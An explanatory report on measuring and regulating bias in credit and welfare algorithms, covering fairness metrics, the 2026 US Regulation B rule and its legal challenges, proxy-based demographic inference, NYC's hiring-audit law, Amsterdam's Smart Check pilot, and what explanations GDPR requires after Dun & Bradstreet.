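The selection-rate ratio is the easiest measure to defend when the labels are unreliable, because it doesn't use them. A lender can also calculate it immediately. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates hard to justify for predictions of reoffending but well suited to hiring or university admissions, where an organisation may want proportional representation or the law may require it. In lending, the main objection is that the measure ignores risk. The lender could equalise approval rates by approving group B's riskiest applicants, many of whom would default and damage their credit records.

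The case for equal false positive rates is that applicants who would repay have done nothing to deserve higher risk scores than similar people in another group, as Kleinberg and colleagues argue. Equal false negative rates apply the same principle to applicants who would default, so that the lender is not more lenient towards those in one group than in another.

Calibration and predictive value matter most to the person who uses the scores. If a score of 8% meant a true risk of 8% in group A and 12% in group B, a loan officer who knew this would have a reason to treat applicants with the same score differently depending on their group. But calibration alone is a weak safeguard. A model that gave every applicant in group B a score of 20% would be perfectly calibrated for that group, and the lender would refuse all 3,000 of them, including the 2,400 who would repay.

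Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a measure, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The choice depends on values because each measure protects different people from different errors. It also depends on facts, such as how reliable the lender's labels are and how much harm each kind of error does.

If the lender reduced group B's false positive rate to 6.7% and kept its PPV at 0.5, the identity implies that the group's false negative rate would rise from 40% to 73%. Each month the lender would approve another 200 creditworthy people in group B and another 200 who would default. At a gain of 100 per repaid loan and a loss of 900 per default, it would be 160,000 a month worse off. Chouldechova found a similar trade-off in COMPAS, where equalising the false positive rates in this way would have raised the false negative rate for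 black defendants to about 70%.

Chouldechova suggests that it may be better, at least in some cases, to let positive predictive value differ between groups, for example by using a different cut-off for each. A US lender would have difficulty doing this because, under federal credit law, directly considering a protected attribute when evaluating an application typically counts as discrimination in itself.

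### US credit law since July 2026

Anti-discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effect, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

The main US law on discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. It prohibits discrimination on grounds including race, religion, sex, marital status and age, although it allows statistically sound scoring systems to consider age. Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test". Under this test, a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably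 meet as well by less unequal means.

Suppose the credit model used how long applicants had lived at their current address, and that removing this input would raise group B's approval rate from 76% to 80% without making the predictions less accurate. Under the effects test, the lender would have struggled to defend the input. Predicting default is a legitimate need, but the lender could have met it equally well with a smaller disparity.

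The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, removed the effects test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) says that ECOA does not recognise disparate impact. Neutral criteria are now unlawful under Regulation B only if they act as proxies for protected characteristics and someone designed or applied them to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. The lender could therefore keep the address input unless it had chosen that input to disadvantage group B. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups.

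The CFPB's main argument is about ECOA's wording. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, relying heavily on a phrase that refers to effects ("otherwise make unavailable"). ECOA has no such phrase and prohibits only discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics. The Federal Reserve relied on congressional reports when it introduced the effects test, but the CFPB considers those reports insufficient without support in the statute's text.

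Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics argued that the Supreme Court had used the words "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact in a 1971 employment case, shortly before Congress wrote ECOA. They also pointed out that ECOA tells courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that violations can be unintentional. The CFPB answers that this provision may simply distinguish degrees of intent.

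The 2015 ruling also applied disparate impact to a section of the Fair Housing Act that has no effects-based wording, which is a harder problem for the CFPB. The CFPB responds that a neighbouring exemption for property appraisers would have been pointless unless that section covered disparate impact, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption. The distinction is reasonable, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. By the CFPB's own count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does and two have assumed so without deciding, although a higher court vacated one of the two rulings that found it does, on other grounds.

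The two sides also disagree about what the effects test does in practice. The CFPB is concerned that it burdens developers of AI models that could extend credit to more people, and that it encourages lenders to consider race or sex when they design their policies, which the Constitution may forbid. Critics say the CFPB gave no examples of lenders doing this. They argue that disparate impact matters especially for AI models because intentional discrimination is hard to prove.

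The critics have the stronger point about how models work, because an input can become a proxy for ethnicity during training without anyone intending it. A rule that depends on intent will not cover such a proxy, however large the disparity. This does not show that ECOA covers the problem, since Congress may have left a gap.

The new rule also leaves lenders unsure whether they may still estimate applicants' demographics to test for disparities. These estimates matter because lenders often do not hold data on protected attributes. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that the practice is allowed, but it declined to add this to the rule. It also declined to say whether statistical evidence alone could establish disparate treatment, leaving that to the courts.

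### Challenges to the rule

Two non-profit fair housing and lending groups and two fair lending consultancies sued the CFPB over its Regulation B final rule in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. The consultancies have a commercial interest in demand for fair lending analysis. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the CFPB's authority, and that it is invalid because of how the government appointed the agency's acting director.

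The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders are subject to it unless a court sets it aside. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority there may well side with the CFPB.

The National Urban League and an association of community development organisations brought a second case in Massachusetts on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, cites evidence that lenders still refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. The courts now have to decide whether such a disparity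 can be unlawful without proof of intent.

### Other laws that cover unequal effects

The CFPB's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims. According to LexBlog (2026), the rule will probably matter most for loans outside that law, such as credit cards, personal loans and many car loans. If the invented lender offers unsecured personal loans, it is among the businesses the rule affects most.

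State laws may still apply to it. New Jersey recently adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association argues lenders could comply only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law prohibits. This resembles the CFPB's concern about the effects test. The argument is strongest where a lender would have to use different cut-offs for different groups, and weaker where the lender could drop an unnecessary input, as in the address example.

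Colorado has moved in the opposite direction from New Jersey. A 2024 law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, before the 2024 law took effect. The replacement eliminates the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

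The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 and covers lending decisions, with exemptions for some organisations that comply with other laws. It relies mainly on notices, records, human review and a duty to explain adverse decisions. Existing discrimination law still applies. The act sets out how to divide fault between developers and deployers in lawsuits under that law (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It also voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory acts (Holland & Knight, 2026). If the lender bought its credit model, it could not use the contract to pass liability for its own discrimination to the supplier.

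A Colorado lender therefore no longer has a general duty to look for bias in advance, but it can still be liable for discrimination it failed to notice if an applicant sues under a law that covers unequal effects.

EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact. It occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The claimant does not have to prove intent. Assessing credit risk is a legitimate aim, so a dispute about the lender's model would probably depend on whether the lender needed that particular model, with those inputs, to do so.

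Legal protection depends on the characteristic that distinguishes the groups. EU directives prohibit indirect discrimination in access to goods and services on grounds of ethnic origin and sex, but their rules on age cover employment, not lending. If groups A and B are ethnic groups, the difference between approval rates of 88% and 76% could lead to a claim under these directives. If they are age groups, an applicant would have to rely on other law, such as national legislation.

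## How bias is measured after deployment

To compare groups A and B, the lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to and whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it usually knows neither. It may also have too few applicants from one group to tell a real disparity from chance.

### Applicants whose group is unknown

An organisation needs data on ethnicity to check whether an input such as a postcode is acting as a proxy for ethnicity, according to van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2025).

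One way to fill the gap is to estimate each person's group from their name and address. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers presented in 2008 to improve the race data in healthcare records. It combines the make-up of people with a given surname with information about where each group lives:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

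Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and the other 60% to group A. An applicant with that surname lives in an area where 3% of all group B members and 1% of all group A members live. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for group B and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for group A, so the probability that the applicant belongs to group B is 0.012 / 0.018, or 67%. This result is correct if the population figures are accurate and surname and area are unrelated within each group.

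The lender could then count everyone with a probability above 50% as a member of group B. Alternatively, it could use the weighted method, which counts this applicant as two-thirds of a person in group B and one-third in group A. Either method can give the wrong disparity even if every probability is correct.

Suppose 3,000 applicants each have an 80% probability of belonging to group B, so 2,400 of them do. The other 7,000 applicants include the remaining 600 members of group B. The true approval rates are still 88% for group A and 76% for group B.

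| Situation | True gap | Estimate using a 50% cut-off | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates depend only on the applicant's group | 12 points | 8.6 points | 6.1 points |
| The lender approves 72% of the 3,000 applicants with names and addresses typical of group B, whichever group they belong to | 12 points | 17.7 points | 12.7 points |

In the first situation, both methods mix members of the two groups, which brings the averages closer together. In the second, the cut-off method exaggerates the gap because it misses the members of group B with the highest approval rate.

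*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) tested both methods on public US mortgage records, which include applicants' race, using only location as a proxy for race. The cut-off method's error depended heavily on the cut-off chosen. The weighted method understated the disparity because approval rates differed by race within the same location. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the weighted method is accurate in large samples if race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, location and other recorded characteristics. This assumption is awkward for a lender testing for discrimination because it rules out much of what the lender is looking for.

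The direction of the error also varies in practice. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), two studies of mortgage data found that BISG tended to overstate racial disparities, but a later study of loan approvals found that proxies understated them. The paper also describes a correction called BIRDiE, which assumes that surnames are unrelated to outcomes among people of the same race, location and other characteristics. This assumption would fail if loan officers reacted to the names themselves.

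Better predictions of race may not fix inaccurate disparity estimates. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) improves the predictions by adding contextual information, but it also cites earlier work that found only a weak relationship between a proxy's accuracy and the accuracy of the resulting disparity estimate. A lender should therefore treat a disparity based on inferred groups as a reason to investigate, not as a precise measurement.

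The lender could instead ask applicants for their ethnicity, although some will not answer. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied 116 bias audits of hiring tools and found that 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. They calculated how much the missing answers could matter. If an employer selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants gave no answer, then

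s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose 1,000 of the lender's 10,000 applicants don't state their group, and the lender approves 2,052 of the 2,700 known members of group B (76%). Group B's true approval rate could be from 55% to 82%. If group A's rate is 88%, the selection-rate ratio is between 0.63 and 0.94.

These bounds are for an outsider who knows only how many answers are missing. The lender also knows its decisions on those 1,000 people. Suppose it approved 844 and refused 156. In the worst case, everyone refused belongs to group B and everyone approved to group A, which gives a ratio of 0.80. If the groups are reversed, the ratio is 0.95. The lender can therefore narrow the range considerably without learning anyone's ethnicity.

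A third option is for a trusted third party to hold the sensitive data and return only group totals. Journalists used a related arrangement for Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

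### Sensitive data under Article 4a

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The prohibition doesn't cover age or sex. One exception is explicit consent, but van Bekkum notes that an organisation often cannot obtain valid consent. Loan applicants, for example, may feel they can't refuse.

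Since 27 July 2026, the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* has provided another legal ground. Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. So may deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI, if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The previous rule, Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a sets six conditions:

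- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- It strictly controls and documents access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

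The deletion rule makes continued monitoring harder. A lender that corrected a disparity in March and then deleted its ethnicity data would have to collect new data to find out whether the disparity had returned by September. The ban on access by other parties also appears to make it harder to have a third party hold the data, though the lender could run an outside auditor's tests itself, as Amsterdam did.

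In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the extension in principle but objected to parts of the draft in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). The draft required only that the processing be "necessary", and they wanted to keep the existing rule's stricter standard. They also wanted to limit the use of sensitive data in lower-risk systems to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm, and warned that the word "may" left it unclear whether organisations had a duty to look for bias.

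The final text addresses most of this. It requires strict necessity throughout and lists the kinds of harm that justify the processing, but does not say how serious a harm must be. It also states that extending the permission to deployers and lower-risk systems creates no obligation to look for bias. A deployer that prefers not to know about a disparity can therefore decline to use the permission, although other laws may still require it to check.

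### Applicants the lender refused

Researchers call the lack of outcomes for refused applicants the selective labels problem. It prevents the lender from comparing false positive rates between groups A and B, though the lender can still compare default rates among approved borrowers in each group.

Reject inference is a family of methods for estimating the missing outcomes. In a simple version, the lender fits a model to approved borrowers and uses it to predict how refused applicants would have done. This works if approved and refused people with the same recorded inputs have the same risk. It fails if loan officers turned people down for reasons missing from the records, because the refused applicants would then be riskier than approved borrowers with the same recorded inputs. Reject inference is also a poor check on the lender's own model. If that model overstates group B's risk and the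 lender uses its scores in place of the missing outcomes, the refusals will appear justified.

A more direct method is to approve a few refused applicants at random. In the invented figures, half the refused applicants in each group would default, so each of these loans would lose the lender an average of 400 (0.5 × 900 − 0.5 × 100). Approving 50 people a month from each group would cost the lender 40,000 a month, or about 12% of its expected profit of 324,000.

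After a year, it would have 600 such loans in each group. Once all the outcomes were known, it could estimate the share of borrowers who repay to within about four percentage points. The estimated false positive rate would be roughly 6% to 7% for group A and 14% to 16% for group B, which is precise enough to establish the gap.

Half of these borrowers would default and damage their credit records, so the lender would also be harming them. It could reduce both its losses and this harm by sampling only people just above the cut-off. At a true risk of 12%, the expected loss is only 20 per loan. But the lender would then learn nothing about applicants with much higher scores, and an error that affects group B could be largest among those applicants.

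### Small groups

Suppose only 60 of a month's applicants came from group B and the lender approved 76% of them. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 60) = 0.108

or about 11 percentage points, so the true approval rate could be anywhere from 65% to 87%. If group A's rate is 88%, the ratio between the two could be as low as 0.74 or as high as 0.99.

A pass-or-fail result does not show this uncertainty. If group B's true approval rate is 76%, its ratio is 0.86, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But with only 60 applicants a month, the lender would fail the test by chance about one month in six. If the true rate were 68%, the ratio would be 0.77, which falls short of the rule, but the lender would still pass about one month in three.

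Reporting the interval is more informative. The lender might act if the whole interval is below 0.8 and collect more data if the interval includes 0.8. A wide interval is not evidence of equal treatment.

The lender could also pool several months of data. A year's 720 applicants would reduce the margin of error to about three points, but pooling can hide a recent change. If group B's approval rate fell from 76% to 60% for the last two months of the year, the annual rate would be 73%, which is still within the margin. It helps to use the monthly figures to find large, sudden changes and the annual figure to find small, lasting ones.

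### Decisions that become training data

Lenders often retrain their models on recent loans, so one model's decisions determine which loans the next one is trained on. Suppose the model predicts a 12% risk of default for some of group B's applicants when their true risk is 8%. The lender refuses them all, so no repayments enter the data to correct the estimate. If the model instead predicts 8% when the true risk is 12%, the lender approves the applicants, sees more defaults than predicted and corrects the model. Retraining therefore tends to correct risk estimates that are too low but not those that are too high.

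Fraud investigations can create a different loop. Suppose 5% of each of two groups make errors in their benefit claims, but investigators check 40% of one group and 10% of the other. They will record errors for 2% of the first group and 0.5% of the second. If a model is trained on these records with everyone else labelled as honest, it will rate the first group as four times as risky, which will lead to more checks on that group.

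In *The Social Responsibility Stack*, Basir (2025) describes the general feedback loop in which a model's outputs influence human decisions and those decisions change later data. Basir argues for monitoring the whole loop instead of only the model, but the paper is a conceptual proposal and doesn't measure how strong such loops are.

The lender's random approvals can help here too, because they add outcomes for people the model would have refused. If the lender randomly approves 50 of the 720 people in group B whom the model would refuse each month, each of those loans should count about 14 times in training so that the sample represents all 720. However, a few unusual borrowers could then strongly influence the new model.

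### Paired prompts for language models

Testers can give a language model the same request twice, changing only a name or a stated group. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses this method to test agents' decisions about artificial profiles whose names suggest different groups. It measures how often the decision changes within a pair. It also compares scores, since two applicants might both be accepted but one scored lower, and checks whether an agent requests extra evidence about some groups more than others.

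The lender could test its letter-drafting tool in the same way. Suppose it runs 200 fictional refusals twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B, and checks whether each letter explains how to appeal. In 130 pairs both letters do, and in 42 neither does. In 20 pairs only the letter to group A explains it, and in eight only the letter to group B does. Language models vary from run to run, so some pairs would differ even if the names were identical, but these differences should favour each group about equally often. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen by chance about 4% of the time, which is a reason to repeat the test with more pairs.

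The method has two main limits. A name can suggest a person's age or social class as well as their ethnicity, so testers should use many names for each group. More importantly, the test can detect only the effect of the details testers change. A credit model that doesn't use names as an input would pass, even if it relied on postcodes and the lender approved 88% of group A and 76% of group B. *AgentFairBench* therefore presents itself as a screen to use before deployment, whereas a compliance audit would calculate ratios for an organisation's real applicants.

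*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) measures bias in individual hiring decisions and flags those in which it exceeds a threshold. A threshold tuned on one dataset transferred poorly to another, so the paper recommends retuning it for each deployment on a sample of human-labelled cases. A threshold set too low would flag more decisions than human reviewers could handle, while one set too high would miss harmful decisions.

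Most prominent audits of language models concern decisions with serious consequences, such as hiring and child protection, according to *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026). That paper looks for disparities in everyday activities instead. The letter-drafting tool falls between these two categories because it makes no decisions but could affect whether someone appeals against one.

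### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs that did not include sex, nationality or age. The city judged fairness mainly by the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. It could calculate this measure by checking only flagged applications, which partly avoids the problem of selective labels.

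Lighthouse Reports published the following figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

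On the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, although flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. These figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data deserved investigation. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the data probably did not represent ordinary applicants.

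The city then reweighted the training data. Among the cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the opposite among the other cases. In tests before launch, this almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups, but the gap between parents and non-parents grew.

In mid-2023, the city used the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. The original model had shown the opposite pattern for both sex and nationality. The adjusted model also flagged more people than the city intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved investigation. The city announced the end of the project in November 2023, after spending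 roughly €500,000, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging people was too low, because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than in real life. That could explain the number of wrongful flags, but not why they fell more heavily on different groups.

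Chance may have contributed to the disparity. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors. At rates of 20% and 24.4%, the difference would be 2.1 standard errors. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have helped separate a lasting disparity from noise.

It is also unclear how the model compared with caseworkers during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced caseworkers' initial screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the Pulitzer Center's account, a person reviewed the same applications at the same time. The comparison matters because the city's earlier analysis had found that caseworkers were themselves more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. The city went back to caseworker screening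 when it abandoned the model.

In its public register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam had promised to monitor the model's fairness closely during the pilot. The monitoring detected a problem that the tests before launch had missed, and the city acted on it. The entry was last changed in September 2025, but it still says the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It marks the model as out of use but doesn't mention the pilot's results.

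### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Auditors compare selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that produce scores, they compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if its tool produces a large disparity.

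The median can be a poor guide to how an employer uses the tool. If an employer interviews only the top 10% of candidates, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median but have very different chances of an interview.

The *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) also lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is a crude way to deal with small samples. Among 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough to measure well, but among 100 applicants the auditor would have to include a group of three.

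Researchers cannot easily establish how many employers comply. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such tools, and an employer can decide that the law does not cover its tool because staff give other factors at least as much weight. An outsider cannot check that decision, so the study could count the employers that had shown they complied, but not those that had failed to comply.

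Gerchick and colleagues examined the 116 audits that employers and suppliers published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Some of these low ratios may be due to chance, since each audit compares many groups and some are small. But missing data could also hide disparities. Under the bounds described above, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants who gave no answer belonged to the group in question. When the researchers instead divided those applicants among the groups in proportion to the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

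The data also had problems. The law allows an audit to combine data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that published the audit. Some audits used artificial test data. In one, a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores, so the audit could not show how the real tool treated anyone. Some reports from 2024 also appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's, so a new audit did not always show recent performance.

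The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency responsible had found one case of non-compliance in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency.

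The agency agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. These changes could help it find employers that have not carried out a proper audit, but they will not supply the missing information about applicants' race and sex. Without that information, even a compliant audit can be inconclusive.

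## What counts as an explanation and what the law requires

Bias audits compare groups, but a refused loan applicant usually wants to know why the lender refused them in particular. Organisations often use three terms interchangeably to describe what they owe this person. Transparency concerns what an organisation discloses, such as that it uses a model and which data the model takes in. Interpretability is whether people can follow how the model works. Explainability is whether anyone can say why the model produced a given output.

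A system can have one of these without the others. A model made of 500 decision trees would be transparent if the lender published every parameter, but no reader could follow the calculation. A logistic regression with ten inputs is interpretable even if the lender keeps it secret. The lender could at least partly explain one of the 500-tree model's refusals by changing the applicant's inputs and running the model again.

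### Five definitions of explainability

Financial authorities do not agree on what explainability means. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, collected several definitions:

| Authority | What explainability (or a "meaningful explanation") involves | Who has to understand |
|---|---|---|
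| US regulators, jointly | How an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs | Not specified |
| OCC, in its 2021 handbook | How well staff understand the system's decision processes and outcomes | Bank staff |
| OECD | Easily understood information about how the system reached an outcome | People affected by the outcome |
| UK Prudential Regulation Authority | How far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms | Not specified, but presumably non-experts |
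| International Association of Insurance Supervisors | Understandable, transparent and relevant insights into how a system makes decisions | Not specified |

Whether a model counts as explainable depends on the definition used. If the lender's analysts understood its 500-tree model well but told applicants nothing, the model would meet the OCC's definition but not the OECD's. A supplier's claim that its model is "explainable" therefore means little unless the supplier says to whom the model can be explained.

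Sources also disagree on how "interpretability" differs from "explainability". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite IBM, which uses "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" for giving reasons for its output. NIST's general framework nearly reverses this, linking explainability to the mechanism and interpretability to the meaning of the output. An organisation that uses either word in a policy or contract should define it there.

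### Explaining a model and explaining one decision

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the lender's credit model is a logistic regression with three inputs: missed payments in the past year (m), debts in thousands (d) and annual income in thousands (i). The weighted sum that the model converts into a probability of default is

z = −3.2 + 0.7m + 0.1d − 0.01i

An explanation of the model describes how each input affects its predictions in general. Each missed payment doubles the odds of default, each extra 1,000 of debt raises them by about 11%, and each extra 1,000 of income lowers them by 1%. This is accurate, but an applicant cannot learn from it why the lender refused them.

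Consider an applicant with one missed payment, debts of 8,000 and an income of 30,000. For this person z is −2.0, so the predicted risk is 11.9%, and the lender refuses because its cut-off is 10%. One way to explain the decision is to compare the applicant with people who narrowly qualified:

| Input | Refused applicant | Average for people who narrowly qualified | Effect of the difference on z |
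|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.6 | +0.28 |
| Debts | 8,000 | 7,500 | +0.05 |
| Income | 30,000 | 28,000 | −0.02 |

The missed payment accounts for nearly all of the difference. The applicant's income counted slightly in their favour.

A counterfactual explanation instead gives changes to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Without the missed payment, the predicted risk would have been 6.3%. With debts of 6,000 or an income of 50,000, it would have been just under 10%. The lender would have approved the loan in all three cases, so "you would have qualified with an income of 50,000" is true, even though low income did not set this applicant apart from those who qualified. The two methods explain different things, and the lender has to choose which explanation to give.

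The choice of explanation depends on who is asking. An applicant who wants to try again needs to know of a change they can make, such as repaying 2,000 of debt. One who suspects a mistake needs to know about the missed payment that counted against them, because they may be able to prove that they paid on time.

A validator, who checks the model independently of its builders, mainly needs an explanation of the model as a whole. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. These require documentation of a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations, although only a couple mention explainability by name. At the lender, a validator might ask why income has so little weight and whether that is plausible. The validator would also want to examine many individual decisions, since a model that looks sensible in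 general can still produce strange decisions for unusual applicants.

Supervisors need enough information to judge whether a model's outputs are appropriate and to hold the firm responsible for them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that insurance supervisors worry an insurer could underprice risks for some time without noticing, because nobody understood its model. Guidance from the same supervisors recommends more technical detail for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders. If a firm bought its model, the supervisor may also need information that only the supplier has.

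### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on what a company must tell someone after an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a new or extended contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer as not creditworthy.

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The customer complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to provide this information. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more than it already had.

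In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the law. The agency had given the customer a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, but this did not let her understand how it had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but the agency provided nothing further. When the customer asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused, saying the agency had already done enough.

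She challenged the city's refusal before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had assigned to the customer for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

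The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's score, so that the customer could check the agency's account. She had reason to check it, because the information she had received, including the score, indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal found that she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month.

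The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice in 2022. The Court of Justice paused it until it had ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. In December 2023, it held in the SCHUFA case that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. A credit agency therefore cannot always leave the explanation to its client.

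In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. A company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own, because most people could not use either to contest the decision. The company must explain the processing even if it is complex.

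The Court suggested that a national court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible. In such an explanation, the company tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. Because the Court left this decision to the national court, a lender cannot assume that one sentence of this kind will always be enough.

The Court distinguished two possible reasons for the conflicting assessments. If the agency had not given the customer the profile it sent to the operator, she could obtain that profile through her right of access to her own data. If the agency had produced two different results, it also had to explain the difference between them.

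Trade secrets do not justify a blanket refusal either. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

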